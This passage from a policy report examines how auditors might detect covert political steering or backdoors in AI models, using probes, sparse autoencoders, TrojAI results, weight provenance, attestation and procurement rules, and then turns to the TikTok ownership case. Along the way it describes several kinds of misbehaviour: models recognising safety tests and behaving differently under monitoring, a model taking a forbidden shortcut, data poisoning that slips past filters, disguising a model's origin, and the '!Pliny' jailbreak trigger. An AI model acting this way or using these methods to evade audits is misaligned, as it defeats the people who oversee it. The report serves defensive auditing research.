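Auditors using white-box methods look inside the model for signs of steering that may not appear in its answers. As the model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Activations change with the text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

A probe is a simple formula that looks for one kind of content in these numbers. To build one, an auditor collects examples with and without that content, records the activations, and finds the direction in which the two groups differ. In a made-up example with only two numbers, neutral answers average (3, 1) and answers slanted towards a government average (1, 2). Subtracting the first pair from the second gives (−2, 1), so the probe is:

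score = −2 × (first number) + 1 × (second number)

Neutral answers score −5 on average and slanted ones score 0, so the auditor might set the threshold halfway, at −2.5. A new answer with activations (1.5, 2) scores −1, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers.

Probes take little enough compute to run on every conversation, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which probes detected when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. But the auditor needs labelled examples to train a probe, so they have to know roughly what to look for. They also have to choose the examples carefully, because if every slanted example mentions Russia and no neutral one does, the probe may learn to detect the word "Russia" instead of the slant.

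Sparse autoencoders don't require the auditor to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list. Its training minimises:

rebuilding error + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The λ term penalises the network for using many features at once, so each one tends to stand for something specific, such as legal language or a particular country. People or another AI model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

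AuditBench's sparse autoencoder tool recorded the 50 strongest features at each point in 50 general prompts and discarded those that seemed unrelated to one another. On one of the models opposed to AI regulation, the remaining features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. Three other tools did better on that model, so the result supports looking beyond ordinary chat more than it supports sparse autoencoders in particular.

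A feature shows what a model is processing, not which side its answers favor. A feature for Russia would normally be active during a question about Ukraine. It would be more suspicious if it were active during a question about Brazilian farming while similar features for other countries were not.

### Comparing versions and screening the data

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can isolate what changed by running the same ordinary text through both versions and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The differences may point to the subject of the later training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in 2025 Minder and colleagues gave such differences to an AI agent, which identified the subject much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions.

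This method suits products like Abeja's, because anyone can download the Qwen model they are built on. It would reveal little about anything Alibaba had put into Qwen, since both versions would contain it. The method works best when the later training was narrow. A normal update changes a model's coding, tone, safety behaviour and much else, so a slight political change would be one difference among many. AuditBench's models all had narrow extra training, which may make them easier to audit than a real product.

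Auditors can also screen the training data, either by searching for suspicious subjects or by having another AI model grade every example. This is harder when planted examples are rare. Suppose that 250 of a million examples are planted, and the screening program catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10,200 examples, of which only 225 are planted. Still, a team could read that many examples, which it could not realistically do for the full million.

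Screening can bring an investigator closer than the other methods to identifying who planted the material, because there may be a record of who added a planted file. But it fails if the owner hands over a cleaned copy of the data. Even with the real data, reading the examples may not be enough, because some planted ones look harmless. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which traits passed from one model to another through data that seemed innocuous.

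Outsiders can examine the activations of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on their own computers, but they need the company's permission to examine those of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent auditor can therefore investigate many Chinese models more thoroughly than the best American ones.

### What TrojAI found about hidden triggers

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the most sustained search for backdoors, the TrojAI programme. It announced the programme in 2019 and published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), in January 2026. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) gives the example of a vision system that reads stop signs correctly until a small pattern appears in the picture, and then reads them as speed-limit signs.

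The organisers built large sets of models, some clean and some with trojans, and challenged research teams to tell them apart. They scored the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen, and IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. Unlike AuditBench, this design could measure false alarms.

One of the two main strategies was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. A team trains a detector on many models already labeled clean or compromised. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports that it helped to subtract the weights of a clean reference model and then sort the remaining numbers. Sorting helps because two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order.

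Weight analysis is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it became much less effective on large, complex models, where a trojan changes the weights too little to stand out. It also works best with a collection of comparable models, and no outsider has dozens of clean and compromised copies of a leading chatbot.

Trigger inversion starts with a bad behaviour and searches for a trigger that causes it. For the vision system, an auditor would pick a wrong answer, such as "speed limit", and start with a random patch. A program would paste the patch onto many pictures of stop signs and keep adjusting it to make the wrong answer more likely. If a tiny patch works on nearly every picture, the system probably has a trojan. The patch's size matters because almost any system will give the wrong answer if the patch covers the whole sign. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful strategy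 in the contests, though it needed much more computing power.

Language makes the search far harder. A program can adjust the colour of a patch slightly and see whether the result improves, but there is no word halfway between "river" and "treaty". If a model uses 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10^25 possible triggers five fragments long, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. Practical methods avoid testing every combination, but a trigger can also be an idea or the course of a conversation, with no fixed wording to recover. The report concludes that such attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

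TrojAI also found that models develop triggers by accident. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove that anyone put it there, which makes attribution harder.

Removing a trojan without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. The teams could weaken trojans, but a defender could not be sure they were completely gone. A company that found a trigger in a downloaded model would be safer switching to another model than trying to repair the first one.

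### When a model recognises a test

All tests of behaviour assume that a model acts the same way when it isn't being tested, and this assumption is becoming less safe. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They found that many of the properties that let people catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

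Chinese and American models can both recognise tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, thought further tests would reveal little about the model's alignment without substantial extra work.

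Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look good would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse.

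peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems to disagree. When a sentence at the start of the task mentioned a test, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, compared with 34% without it. But the sentence also said that the test measured "agent behaviour", which hints at its purpose, so the two results may be compatible. The experiment took only a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

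The main danger for an audit of covert steering is that the test reveals its purpose. Two hundred questions in a row about Taiwan and Xinjiang would make it obvious. Questions taken from real conversations, with the users' permission, would be harder to recognise as a test.

Steering can be much harder to detect even if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a steered model gives favourable answers about its principal 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the controls. An auditor can detect this difference with about 300 answers per arm. If the model recognises nine in ten tests and answers those as the controls would, the measured gap shrinks to one percentage point, and the auditor needs about 26,000 answers per arm.

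Inside access also helps when a model can recognise that it is being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, white-box work on Anthropic's Mythos model showed that it sometimes recognised tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. A speaker in FAR.AI's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described an experiment that removed the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned being tested, after which covert misbehaviour increased. An auditor could do the same while asking about a suspected principal. If the answers became more favourable to that principal, the ordinary test had probably understated the bias.

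### Has anyone found a secret loyalty in a deployed model?

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed model has a secret loyalty. The closest case in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is a model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. That description matches Grok 4, but users could see its searches for Elon Musk's posts, and xAI says it never intended the behavior. Chinese models' refusals serve a government, but a published law requires much of this behavior.

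The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because audits miss so much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular chatbot has a secret loyalty. If an audit would find such a loyalty 35% of the time, about the rate for ordinary chat in AuditBench, and never reports one that isn't there, a clean result lowers that chance only to 3.3%. An audit that would find it 90% of the time would lower the chance to about 0.5%. If the loyalty appears only in rare circumstances, ordinary chat would probably find it far less often, and a clean result would hardly change the estimate.

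## Whether the origin and history of a model's weights can be proved

A clean audit is weak evidence, so a buyer might also ask a company to prove where its model came from. This is usually called provenance, a verifiable record of who released a model's weights, what data they were trained on and who has changed them since.

A record of a model's origin and history has to show the buyer whether a file is the one the developer released, which earlier model it derives from, what the developer trained it on, and whether the model that inspectors examined is the one now answering users. Each question needs its own tools, and a company can settle one beyond doubt while leaving the other three open.

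### Is this the file the developer released?

Cryptography answers this question almost completely. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces it too. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Changing one of a model's billions of weights alters the hash just as thoroughly.

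Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its weights, and a company downloads a copy of the weights from another website. If the copy produces the published hash, nobody has altered it on the way. An intruder who broke into the developer's site could replace both the weights and the hash, so a careful developer also signs the hash with a private key. Only someone with that key can create the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

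A matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, but not that it is harmless. A developer that had trained a secret loyalty into its model could sign the weights as usual, and they would pass every check. The signature would still make it hard for the developer to deny later that it had released those weights.

Hash checks also fail for innocent reasons. Many services run a compressed copy of a model to save money, and compression changes the file, so an honest service's copy may not match the published hash.

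A company can publish a hash of a model's weights while keeping the weights secret, because the hash reveals nothing useful about them. If OpenAI did this with every release, a regulator that obtained the weights two years later could confirm that they were the ones OpenAI had hashed at release.

### Which earlier model does it derive from?

Comparing two models' weights can help show whether one was built from the other. Developers normally start a new model from random numbers, so two models with separate origins have unrelated weights. Further training usually changes the weights only a little, so the weights of a model built on Alibaba's Qwen will still resemble Qwen's. Comparing hashes doesn't reveal this relationship, because a single step of further training produces a completely different hash.

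One common measure of resemblance multiplies the matching weights of two models, adds up the results and adjusts for the overall size of the numbers:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching weights) / (length of A × length of B)

"Length" here is the square root of the sum of a model's squared weights. In a made-up example with four weights, the original model has (0.50, −0.30, 0.80, −0.10) and the suspected copy has (0.52, −0.29, 0.77, −0.12). Their similarity is 0.999, where 1 is the maximum. An unrelated model with (−0.20, 0.60, 0.40, 0.70) scores −0.03 against the original. A match as close as the copy's could happen by chance with four weights but not with billions.

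A company could try to hide a model's origin by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights without changing the answers. A tester would then have to match up the units before comparing the weights, or use a measure that ignores their order. Heavy retraining also makes the weights less similar to the original model's, and at some point deciding whether one model came from the other becomes a matter of judgment.

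If a model's weights are secret, outsiders can examine only its answers. A developer can plant a fingerprint in advance by training its model to give a particular odd answer to a secret question. If a rival's product gives the same answer, the rival probably copied the model, though the rival can try to train the fingerprint out or filter it. A chatbot's statements about its own origin are weaker evidence. A model from the Japanese company Abeja correctly said that Alibaba Cloud had developed it, but a model can also learn such a sentence from another chatbot's answers.

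Comparing weights does not detect distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. CTGT trained versions of GPT-OSS on DeepSeek's answers, and their weights should still resemble those of GPT-OSS and show no trace of DeepSeek. Distillation can pass on political behaviour, so a buyer also needs to know which model supplied the answers.

Knowing the base model also helps identify who introduced a slant. If the base model answers frankly where the product built on it gives slanted answers, the later developer probably caused the difference, though perhaps not on purpose. If both give the same slanted answers, the product probably inherited them.

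### What did the developer train it on?

It is hard to prove what a model was trained on, because nobody can reconstruct the full training set from its weights. An investigator has to rely on records that the developer made during training.

The most complete record would cover every step of training. Banerjee and Aarne suggest it could include the weights before and after each step, the batch of data, the random seeds and several other quantities, but they expect storage to be a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes. Saving the weights alone after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes.

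A cheaper approach is for the company to save the weights at intervals during training and deposit a hash of each save with an outsider, so that it can't rewrite the history later. An auditor then picks some intervals, reruns training from the saved weights on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the next saved weights. Banerjee and Aarne see promise in making training repeatable enough for this kind of audit, and cite work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. At present, two runs on the same data rarely match exactly, because large groups of chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The auditor therefore has to accept small discrepancies, and a dishonest company might hide a change among them.

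Rerunning a random sample of the training is likely to expose falsification if it is widespread, but not if it is confined to a few intervals. If an auditor reruns 30 of 1,000 recorded intervals, the chance of missing every falsified one is about 4% when the company falsified 100 and 97% when it falsified one. One interval may be all a dishonest developer needs, since Anthropic's researchers planted a behaviour with only 250 documents. The auditor should always include the last few intervals, because less training follows them that could erase anything planted there.

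Even if the record is accurate, someone has to recognise the bad data in it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. For 250 poisoned documents to get past the filter, an attacker would need to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. An owner who controls the filter could exempt the poisoned text from it. Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

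In a separate essay on AI integrity, Banerjee proposes using the finished model to search its own training data for trigger phrases. An auditor who has the complete, unaltered data could run all of it through the model and watch for bad behaviour. A trigger phrase in the data should set that behaviour off. This would take a lot of computing power, and the auditor may need to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

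It would also miss triggers that the data never contained. In one experiment Banerjee describes, researchers trained a model on material about the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film, although no training example had shown this behavior.

Training records could clear an owner as well as implicate one. According to Banerjee, the prompt "!Pliny" was enough to remove Grok 4's safety limits, because xAI had trained it on X posts full of Pliny the Liberator's tricks for getting around such limits. He knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this. An outsider who discovered the trigger might well have suspected xAI of planting it, but a good data record would let investigators trace it to the posts.

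An auditor with a model's training records could also search them directly for Russian propaganda, such as articles from the Pravda network. This group of about 150 websites has published millions of articles designed for the programs that collect text for AI companies. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and affected models. Chatbots do sometimes find them through web search, mostly on narrow subjects with few reliable sources.

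### Is the inspected model the one answering users?

A company could show inspectors a model with no covert steering and serve a different one to the public. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run their hash checks on the weights in use through a hardware-enforced channel. If the company's own software calculates the hash, a dishonest company can make the software report the expected hash.

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the company running the model. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a server starts, a protected part of the hardware hashes the software and weights the server loads, then signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the inspected model. The encrypted connection must also end inside the protected hardware. Otherwise, the company could present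 a valid signed hash from one machine and send answers from another.

The certificate covers only what the hardware measured. A company could load the approved weights and then add slanted instructions, a doctored search index or an output filter. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want security standards to cover hidden instructions, so that users can confirm which instructions the model received. Confirming what is in a search index is harder because the index changes constantly.

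They would also like companies to prove that they trained a model according to a published specification. That is much more ambitious, because a chip can certify which weights it loaded but not whether they produce the promised behaviour.

Attestation also moves some of the trust from the AI company to the chip's manufacturer. A Brazilian official using it to check an American chatbot might have to rely on another American company under the same government. An American official checking a Chinese chatbot on Chinese chips would have the same problem. Where no suitable hardware exists, outsiders can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, though such tests can miss slight alterations.

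### What open weights add

Open weights make several of these checks much easier. Anyone can hash the weights, compare them with those of a suspected ancestor, examine the model's internal activity and retrain it. Chinese and American researchers who distrust each other can work on identical copies. A company that runs the model on its own servers also knows which weights produce the answers its users receive.

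Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, distinguishes two kinds of open model in a contract clause that took effect in October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an "open-weight model" has public weights but private training code and data. A "fully open model" also has its architecture, code and datasets open to inspection. An outsider with enough computing power could try to repeat the training of a fully open model, but not that of an open-weight one.

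Neither kind of openness reveals intent. A developer might have trained its model on a million pages of state media to please its government, or only because the pages were free. Whoever runs an open model can also add hidden instructions to it, so a Malaysian company's customers still have to trust that company, even if they can download the DeepSeek model it uses.

### Controls on the people who train models

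Most evidence about a model's history comes from inside the company, so its value depends on how well the company protects its records. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve any change to the training data and any new release. They recommend storing data on systems that nobody can overwrite, logging every filter applied to it, and recording which model wrote any AI-generated text. For each release, the company should record who approved it, what tests it passed and how the model should behave. An investigator trying to attribute a skew would find that last record especially useful.

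How well each control works against the owner depends mostly on who employs the approvers and keeps the records.

| Control | Against an intruder or a lone employee | Against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hash checks on data and weights | Strong, if the reference hashes are safe | No protection if the owner approved the change |
| Approval by several people | Strong, unless they conspire | Weak, because the owner can replace them |
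| Tamper-evident logs | Good at exposing a change afterwards | Useful if an outsider also holds a copy |
| Rerunning parts of the training | Can expose unrecorded changes | Useful if an outsider chooses which parts |
| Hardware attestation | Exposes swapped weights | Exposes a swap, but not steering in the approved weights |

A log's reliability depends heavily on who holds the records. In one common design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. That stops an employee from quietly editing the log, but an owner with the only copy could rebuild the whole chain with new hashes. If the company sent the latest hash to a regulator every day, a rebuilt chain would not match the regulator's records. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets, but it would not expose an unrecorded instruction that an executive gave by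 phone.

Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for the danger from executives. Volkswagen is the closest comparison because its cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The company built the deception into its own product, so protecting the software from intruders would not have prevented it.

Their main recommendations would do less about this danger. They propose voluntary security standards, starting with protection against disgruntled employees and criminal groups with budgets of up to $1 million. They also want government teams to try breaking into AI companies, beginning with one or two companies that volunteer. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Such exercises could show whether a spy can alter a model, but they would not reveal whether the chief executive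 has altered one. To constrain its executives, a company would have to give some control to people it cannot dismiss, for example by requiring an outside auditor's signature before a release can run.

Banerjee and Aarne admit that these measures also slow developers down. Banerjee suspects that some companies move so fast that they may skip checks even when they already have the information to do them.

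### What the US government asks of suppliers

Governments can demand some of these records as a condition of buying a model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells federal agencies how to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued the memorandum in December 2025. One of the order's principles comes close to a ban on covert steering. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

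Agencies must request four things from any company selling them a language model: its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. They may also ask for other information, such as the hidden instructions and the results of tests for bias. Two of the optional questions are directly about provenance: what training took place outside the United States and in which country, and what changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.

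A company selling a product built on Qwen would have to mention China if it answered these questions truthfully. But agencies don't have to ask them, and Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The list has no equivalent question about changes made to satisfy Washington. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

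Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for stricter rules on government AI, has criticised the memorandum for relying on suppliers to assess themselves. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points out that the memorandum requires neither a minimum level of detail in model cards nor independent testing. xAI first released Grok 4 without a model card, and its card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the leading developers already had contracts. Complaints about biased answers can go only to the supplier. Hickok also objects that suppliers don't have to identify the outside datasets and tools in their models.

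Her criticism is especially serious for covert steering, because a company that hides a change from its users has little reason to report it in a model card. The questions still have some value, because agencies can require answers before they pay and end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. That threat works only if someone other than the supplier can discover that an answer was false.

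The GSA's new clause partly provides that check. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause lets the government run its own automated tests for bias and truthfulness and suspend a model at any time. Suppliers must also give notice within seven days of a material change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. The supplier judges which changes qualify, so the government would need to keep repeating its tests to catch unreported ones.

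The GSA had considered stricter rules on origin. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It required contractors to use only such systems and banned foreign components, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After industry objected, a June draft replaced the ban with a preference for models from American companies free of foreign control. It also exempted contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets. The GSA asked for comments on whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly change a model's outputs without any change of contractor.

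Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass its foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. The distinction is sensible because a model's nationality matters less when outsiders can examine its data, provided that someone actually does.

Neither the memorandum's compulsory list nor the June draft's disclosure terms would reveal to the public which model a product is built on. But a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, would require the developer of a covered model derived from another covered model to publish a link to the earlier model's disclosures. This would apply even if the developer built on the earlier model through an online interface instead of downloading it. Fully open-source models would be exempt. The bill went to a committee on 26 March 2026,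 and LegiScan's record of its progress, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action by the end of August. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### When the inspector is a suspect

All official American evaluators belong to the executive branch, which could itself be the principal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that these agencies have good reason to look for models that favour China or an AI company, but little reason to look for ones that favour the president's own officials. The government also has great power over the developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control chip export licences and antitrust cases. A company might therefore adjust its model to please officials without being asked.

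The Foundation doesn't claim that this has happened. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, either within the Government Accountability Office or as a new body, with the power to test the models that government offices use and publish the results where possible. Congress has political interests too, but the inspectors wouldn't work for the officials whose models they test. The Foundation suggests that developers might welcome this because they could tell any official who wanted a hidden bias that the inspectors would find it, though auditors can't yet guarantee that.

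Banerjee is less worried about a backdoor that makes a model mildly prefer one political actor, which he argues isn't very dangerous because it won't change the world dramatically. The Foundation responds to this kind of argument by noting that offices in every branch of government now use the same few models to draft memos and summarise evidence. A preference that matters little in one memo might matter a good deal across thousands. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check each other's work, a partial safeguard that requires no proof of provenance. It would help against one company's secret loyalty, but less if the models were built on the same base model or their developers were all trying to please the same government.

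China's regulator has a similar conflict of interest, because it receives developers' filings but serves the government, which is the most likely party to be behind any covert steering. The regulator may know more than any foreign auditor about how a model came to have its political slant, but it has no reason to treat a tilt towards Beijing as a fault.

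## What TikTok's change of ownership in the United States settled

The American government had its own conflict of interest when it approved the sale of TikTok. The 2024 law left it to the president to decide whether a sale had ended foreign control of the app. In January 2026 President Trump accepted a sale whose buyers included Oracle, the company of his ally Larry Ellison. ByteDance gave up most of the American business but kept the algorithm.

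### The new company

The TikTok USDS Joint Venture took over the American app on 22 January 2026. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, ByteDance holds 19.9%, just below the 20% stake that the law can treat as foreign control. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX hold 15% each, and eight smaller investors share the remaining 35.1%.

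The venture keeps American users' data and the algorithm in Oracle's cloud, and it decides which videos moderators remove. It also promised to retrain the algorithm on American data. But ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. ByteDance's own companies kept advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States, along with the systems that let Americans and foreigners see each other's videos. Some American staff also stayed with ByteDance, according to a memo obtained by Business Insider and described in Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

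Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observed that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years ago. Much of that plan, known as Project Texas, does survive in the deal.

| | Project Texas (2022 draft) | Joint venture (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the American unit | ByteDance | ByteDance 19.9%, other investors 80.1% |
| Board | Three directors with government approval and no ByteDance ties | Seven directors, including TikTok's global chief executive |
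| Algorithm | ByteDance writes it; American staff train it in Oracle's cloud | ByteDance licenses it; the venture retrains it and keeps it in Oracle's cloud |
| Oracle's role | Cloud host and code reviewer | Cloud host, code reviewer and 15% owner |
| Government's powers | Approve directors, reject staff, order a shutdown | None in the founding announcement |

In 2024 ByteDance still controlled the subsidiary that was supposed to check its work. The main improvement is that ByteDance now has too few votes to replace the venture's directors, so a manager can refuse a suspicious change to the ranker without fearing that ByteDance will fire them.

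Other protections are weaker than in the draft. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the new board, but the draft barred anyone with ties to ByteDance. Oracle now owns part of the business it inspects, so it would lose money if it exposed a scandal there. The draft also gave officials outside the company a way to intervene, and the announcement includes no replacement.

### The censorship claims of January 2026

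Users complained within 48 hours. Lorenz (2026) reported that many leading creators lost much of their audience and blamed the algorithm for throttling videos that criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or supported Palestinians. Some users couldn't type "Epstein", the late sex offender's name, in private messages. TikTok attributed most of the problems to a power outage at a data centre and said a technical glitch had blocked the word. California's governor and some European lawmakers asked for investigations.

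Guinaudeau, Rutherford and six colleagues tested the claims of censorship in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They first checked whether people could still post about ICE and about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, who were both shot dead in January. They reported in Good Authority that the number of public videos mentioning each subject fell on the morning of 25 January, when the outage began, and recovered 24 hours later.

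The researchers then compared views of more than 100,000 videos on political subjects and on harmless ones such as recipes and the Oscars. Views fell to almost zero on every subject and then began to rebound, according to the NPR report in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). An owner who wanted to protect ICE from criticism would have no reason to hide recipes, so the outage is a much better explanation for the drop.

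The study can't rule out smaller interventions. Guinaudeau and his colleagues noted that the company could have removed or demoted a few posts without affecting the overall trends, and they had no access to private messages. A subtle change would also be hard to find because the outage came three days after the transfer, during a surge of political news. If videos about ICE had recovered to only 97% of the views they would otherwise have had, nobody outside the company could have told whether it had demoted them or the public had lost interest.

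A TikTok spokeswoman said that the company had not changed its algorithm since the new investors arrived. Guinaudeau told NPR that researchers could notice a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political content, but had no way to verify a statement like hers.

### From Beijing to the White House

Before the sale, most suspicion concerned China, but many of the January complaints were about Ellison, whose family had already bought and overhauled the television network CBS. Trump encouraged this suspicion by announcing that "Great American Patriots and Investors" would own TikTok and that it would be "an important Voice". Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that the 2024 law had in effect let the president choose the owners, so the company would have to show that it wasn't biased in his favour.

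The lawsuit Tan v. Trump, which seeks to have the sale declared unlawful, gives a longer list of possible motives. In *Procedural Motions* (Ballou, 2026), the challengers' lawyer alleges that MGX used the Trump family's cryptocurrency for a $2 billion investment, and that the founder of another buyer, Susquehanna, gave $16 million to a political committee supporting Trump. He also alleges that the buyers paid $14 billion after the administration turned away a rival group offering $20 billion. In April the venture hired a Republican lobbying firm whose team includes a former official from Trump's first administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok US Adds New Trio of Trump-Linked Lobbyists From Valcour* (2026).

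All of this concerns motive. Ellison's closeness to Trump doesn't prove that he has tilted the feed, just as ByteDance's closeness to Beijing doesn't prove that it did. The United Arab Emirates also belongs on the list of parties on whose behalf the feed might be tilted, because its sovereign wealth fund backs MGX, and an MGX executive sits on the venture's security committee. The 2024 law doesn't treat the Emirates as an adversary, but a government that isn't hostile may still want favourable coverage.

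An auditor looking for a tilt towards Trump would have to allow for the one that was already there. Ibrahim and colleagues found that TikTok's recommendations favoured Republican content in 2024, when ByteDance controlled the feed. A skew in 2026 could therefore be evidence against Oracle only if it had grown or otherwise changed after January.

Data that Ibrahim and Girmay collected in April 2026, under the new owners, count against the strongest version of the accusation. They found no moderate or large suppression of either pro-Trump or anti-Trump accounts. But TikTok's public view counts combine viewers in every country, so they could partly hide a penalty that applied only in the United States.

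### The Justice Department's opinion

A separate December 2022 law kept TikTok off federal employees' work devices. It covered TikTok and any successor developed or provided by ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 16 July 2026, in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act*, that the law no longer applied to the American app.

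The Office reasoned that ByteDance didn't provide the app, because the venture ran it, and didn't develop it, because the venture was revising the algorithm, the app's most important component. The Office also reasoned that ByteDance's 19.9% stake was not ownership, because "owned" in this law meant a controlling stake. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) used its headline to mock this reading as a ruling that "owned" no longer means "owned".

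That step is easier to defend than Techdirt's headline suggests, because the 2024 law also uses a 20% threshold. The 2022 law makes no exception for a sale, so the Office admitted that Congress might have wanted a stricter rule for government devices. But it thought the ordinary meaning of corporate ownership favoured its own reading.

The claim about development is weaker. Retraining a model changes some of its weights but keeps most of the original developer's design. The Japanese company Abeja retrained Alibaba's Qwen, and the retrained model still sometimes gave the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang. The Office's reasoning would imply that Alibaba did not develop the software behind Abeja's product.

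In February the Office had advised the White House that the ban would lapse if the facts showed the old risks were gone. Its evidence about how the venture operates came from a 6 March letter by AnnaLou Tirol, the venture's general counsel, and it accepted her account four days later. The Office cited no inspection, audit report or test of the algorithm.

Official descriptions of the algorithm also became more definite over time, but no published evidence explains why. In January, the venture promised to retrain it. In February, TikTok's spokeswoman said nothing had changed. In March, Tirol wrote that the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" it, which could describe work that had barely begun. The summary at the top of the July opinion states that the venture "has revised" the algorithm. The work may have been finished by then, but the opinion doesn't show that it was.

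*Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026), a three-sentence memorandum that relied on the opinion, ended the device ban on 10 August. Neither document settles whether anyone is steering the feed. The Office read the law as a way to stop American data from reaching the Chinese government. Even if Oracle kept every federal employee's data safe in its cloud, the app could still show those employees a biased selection of videos.

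### Updates from ByteDance

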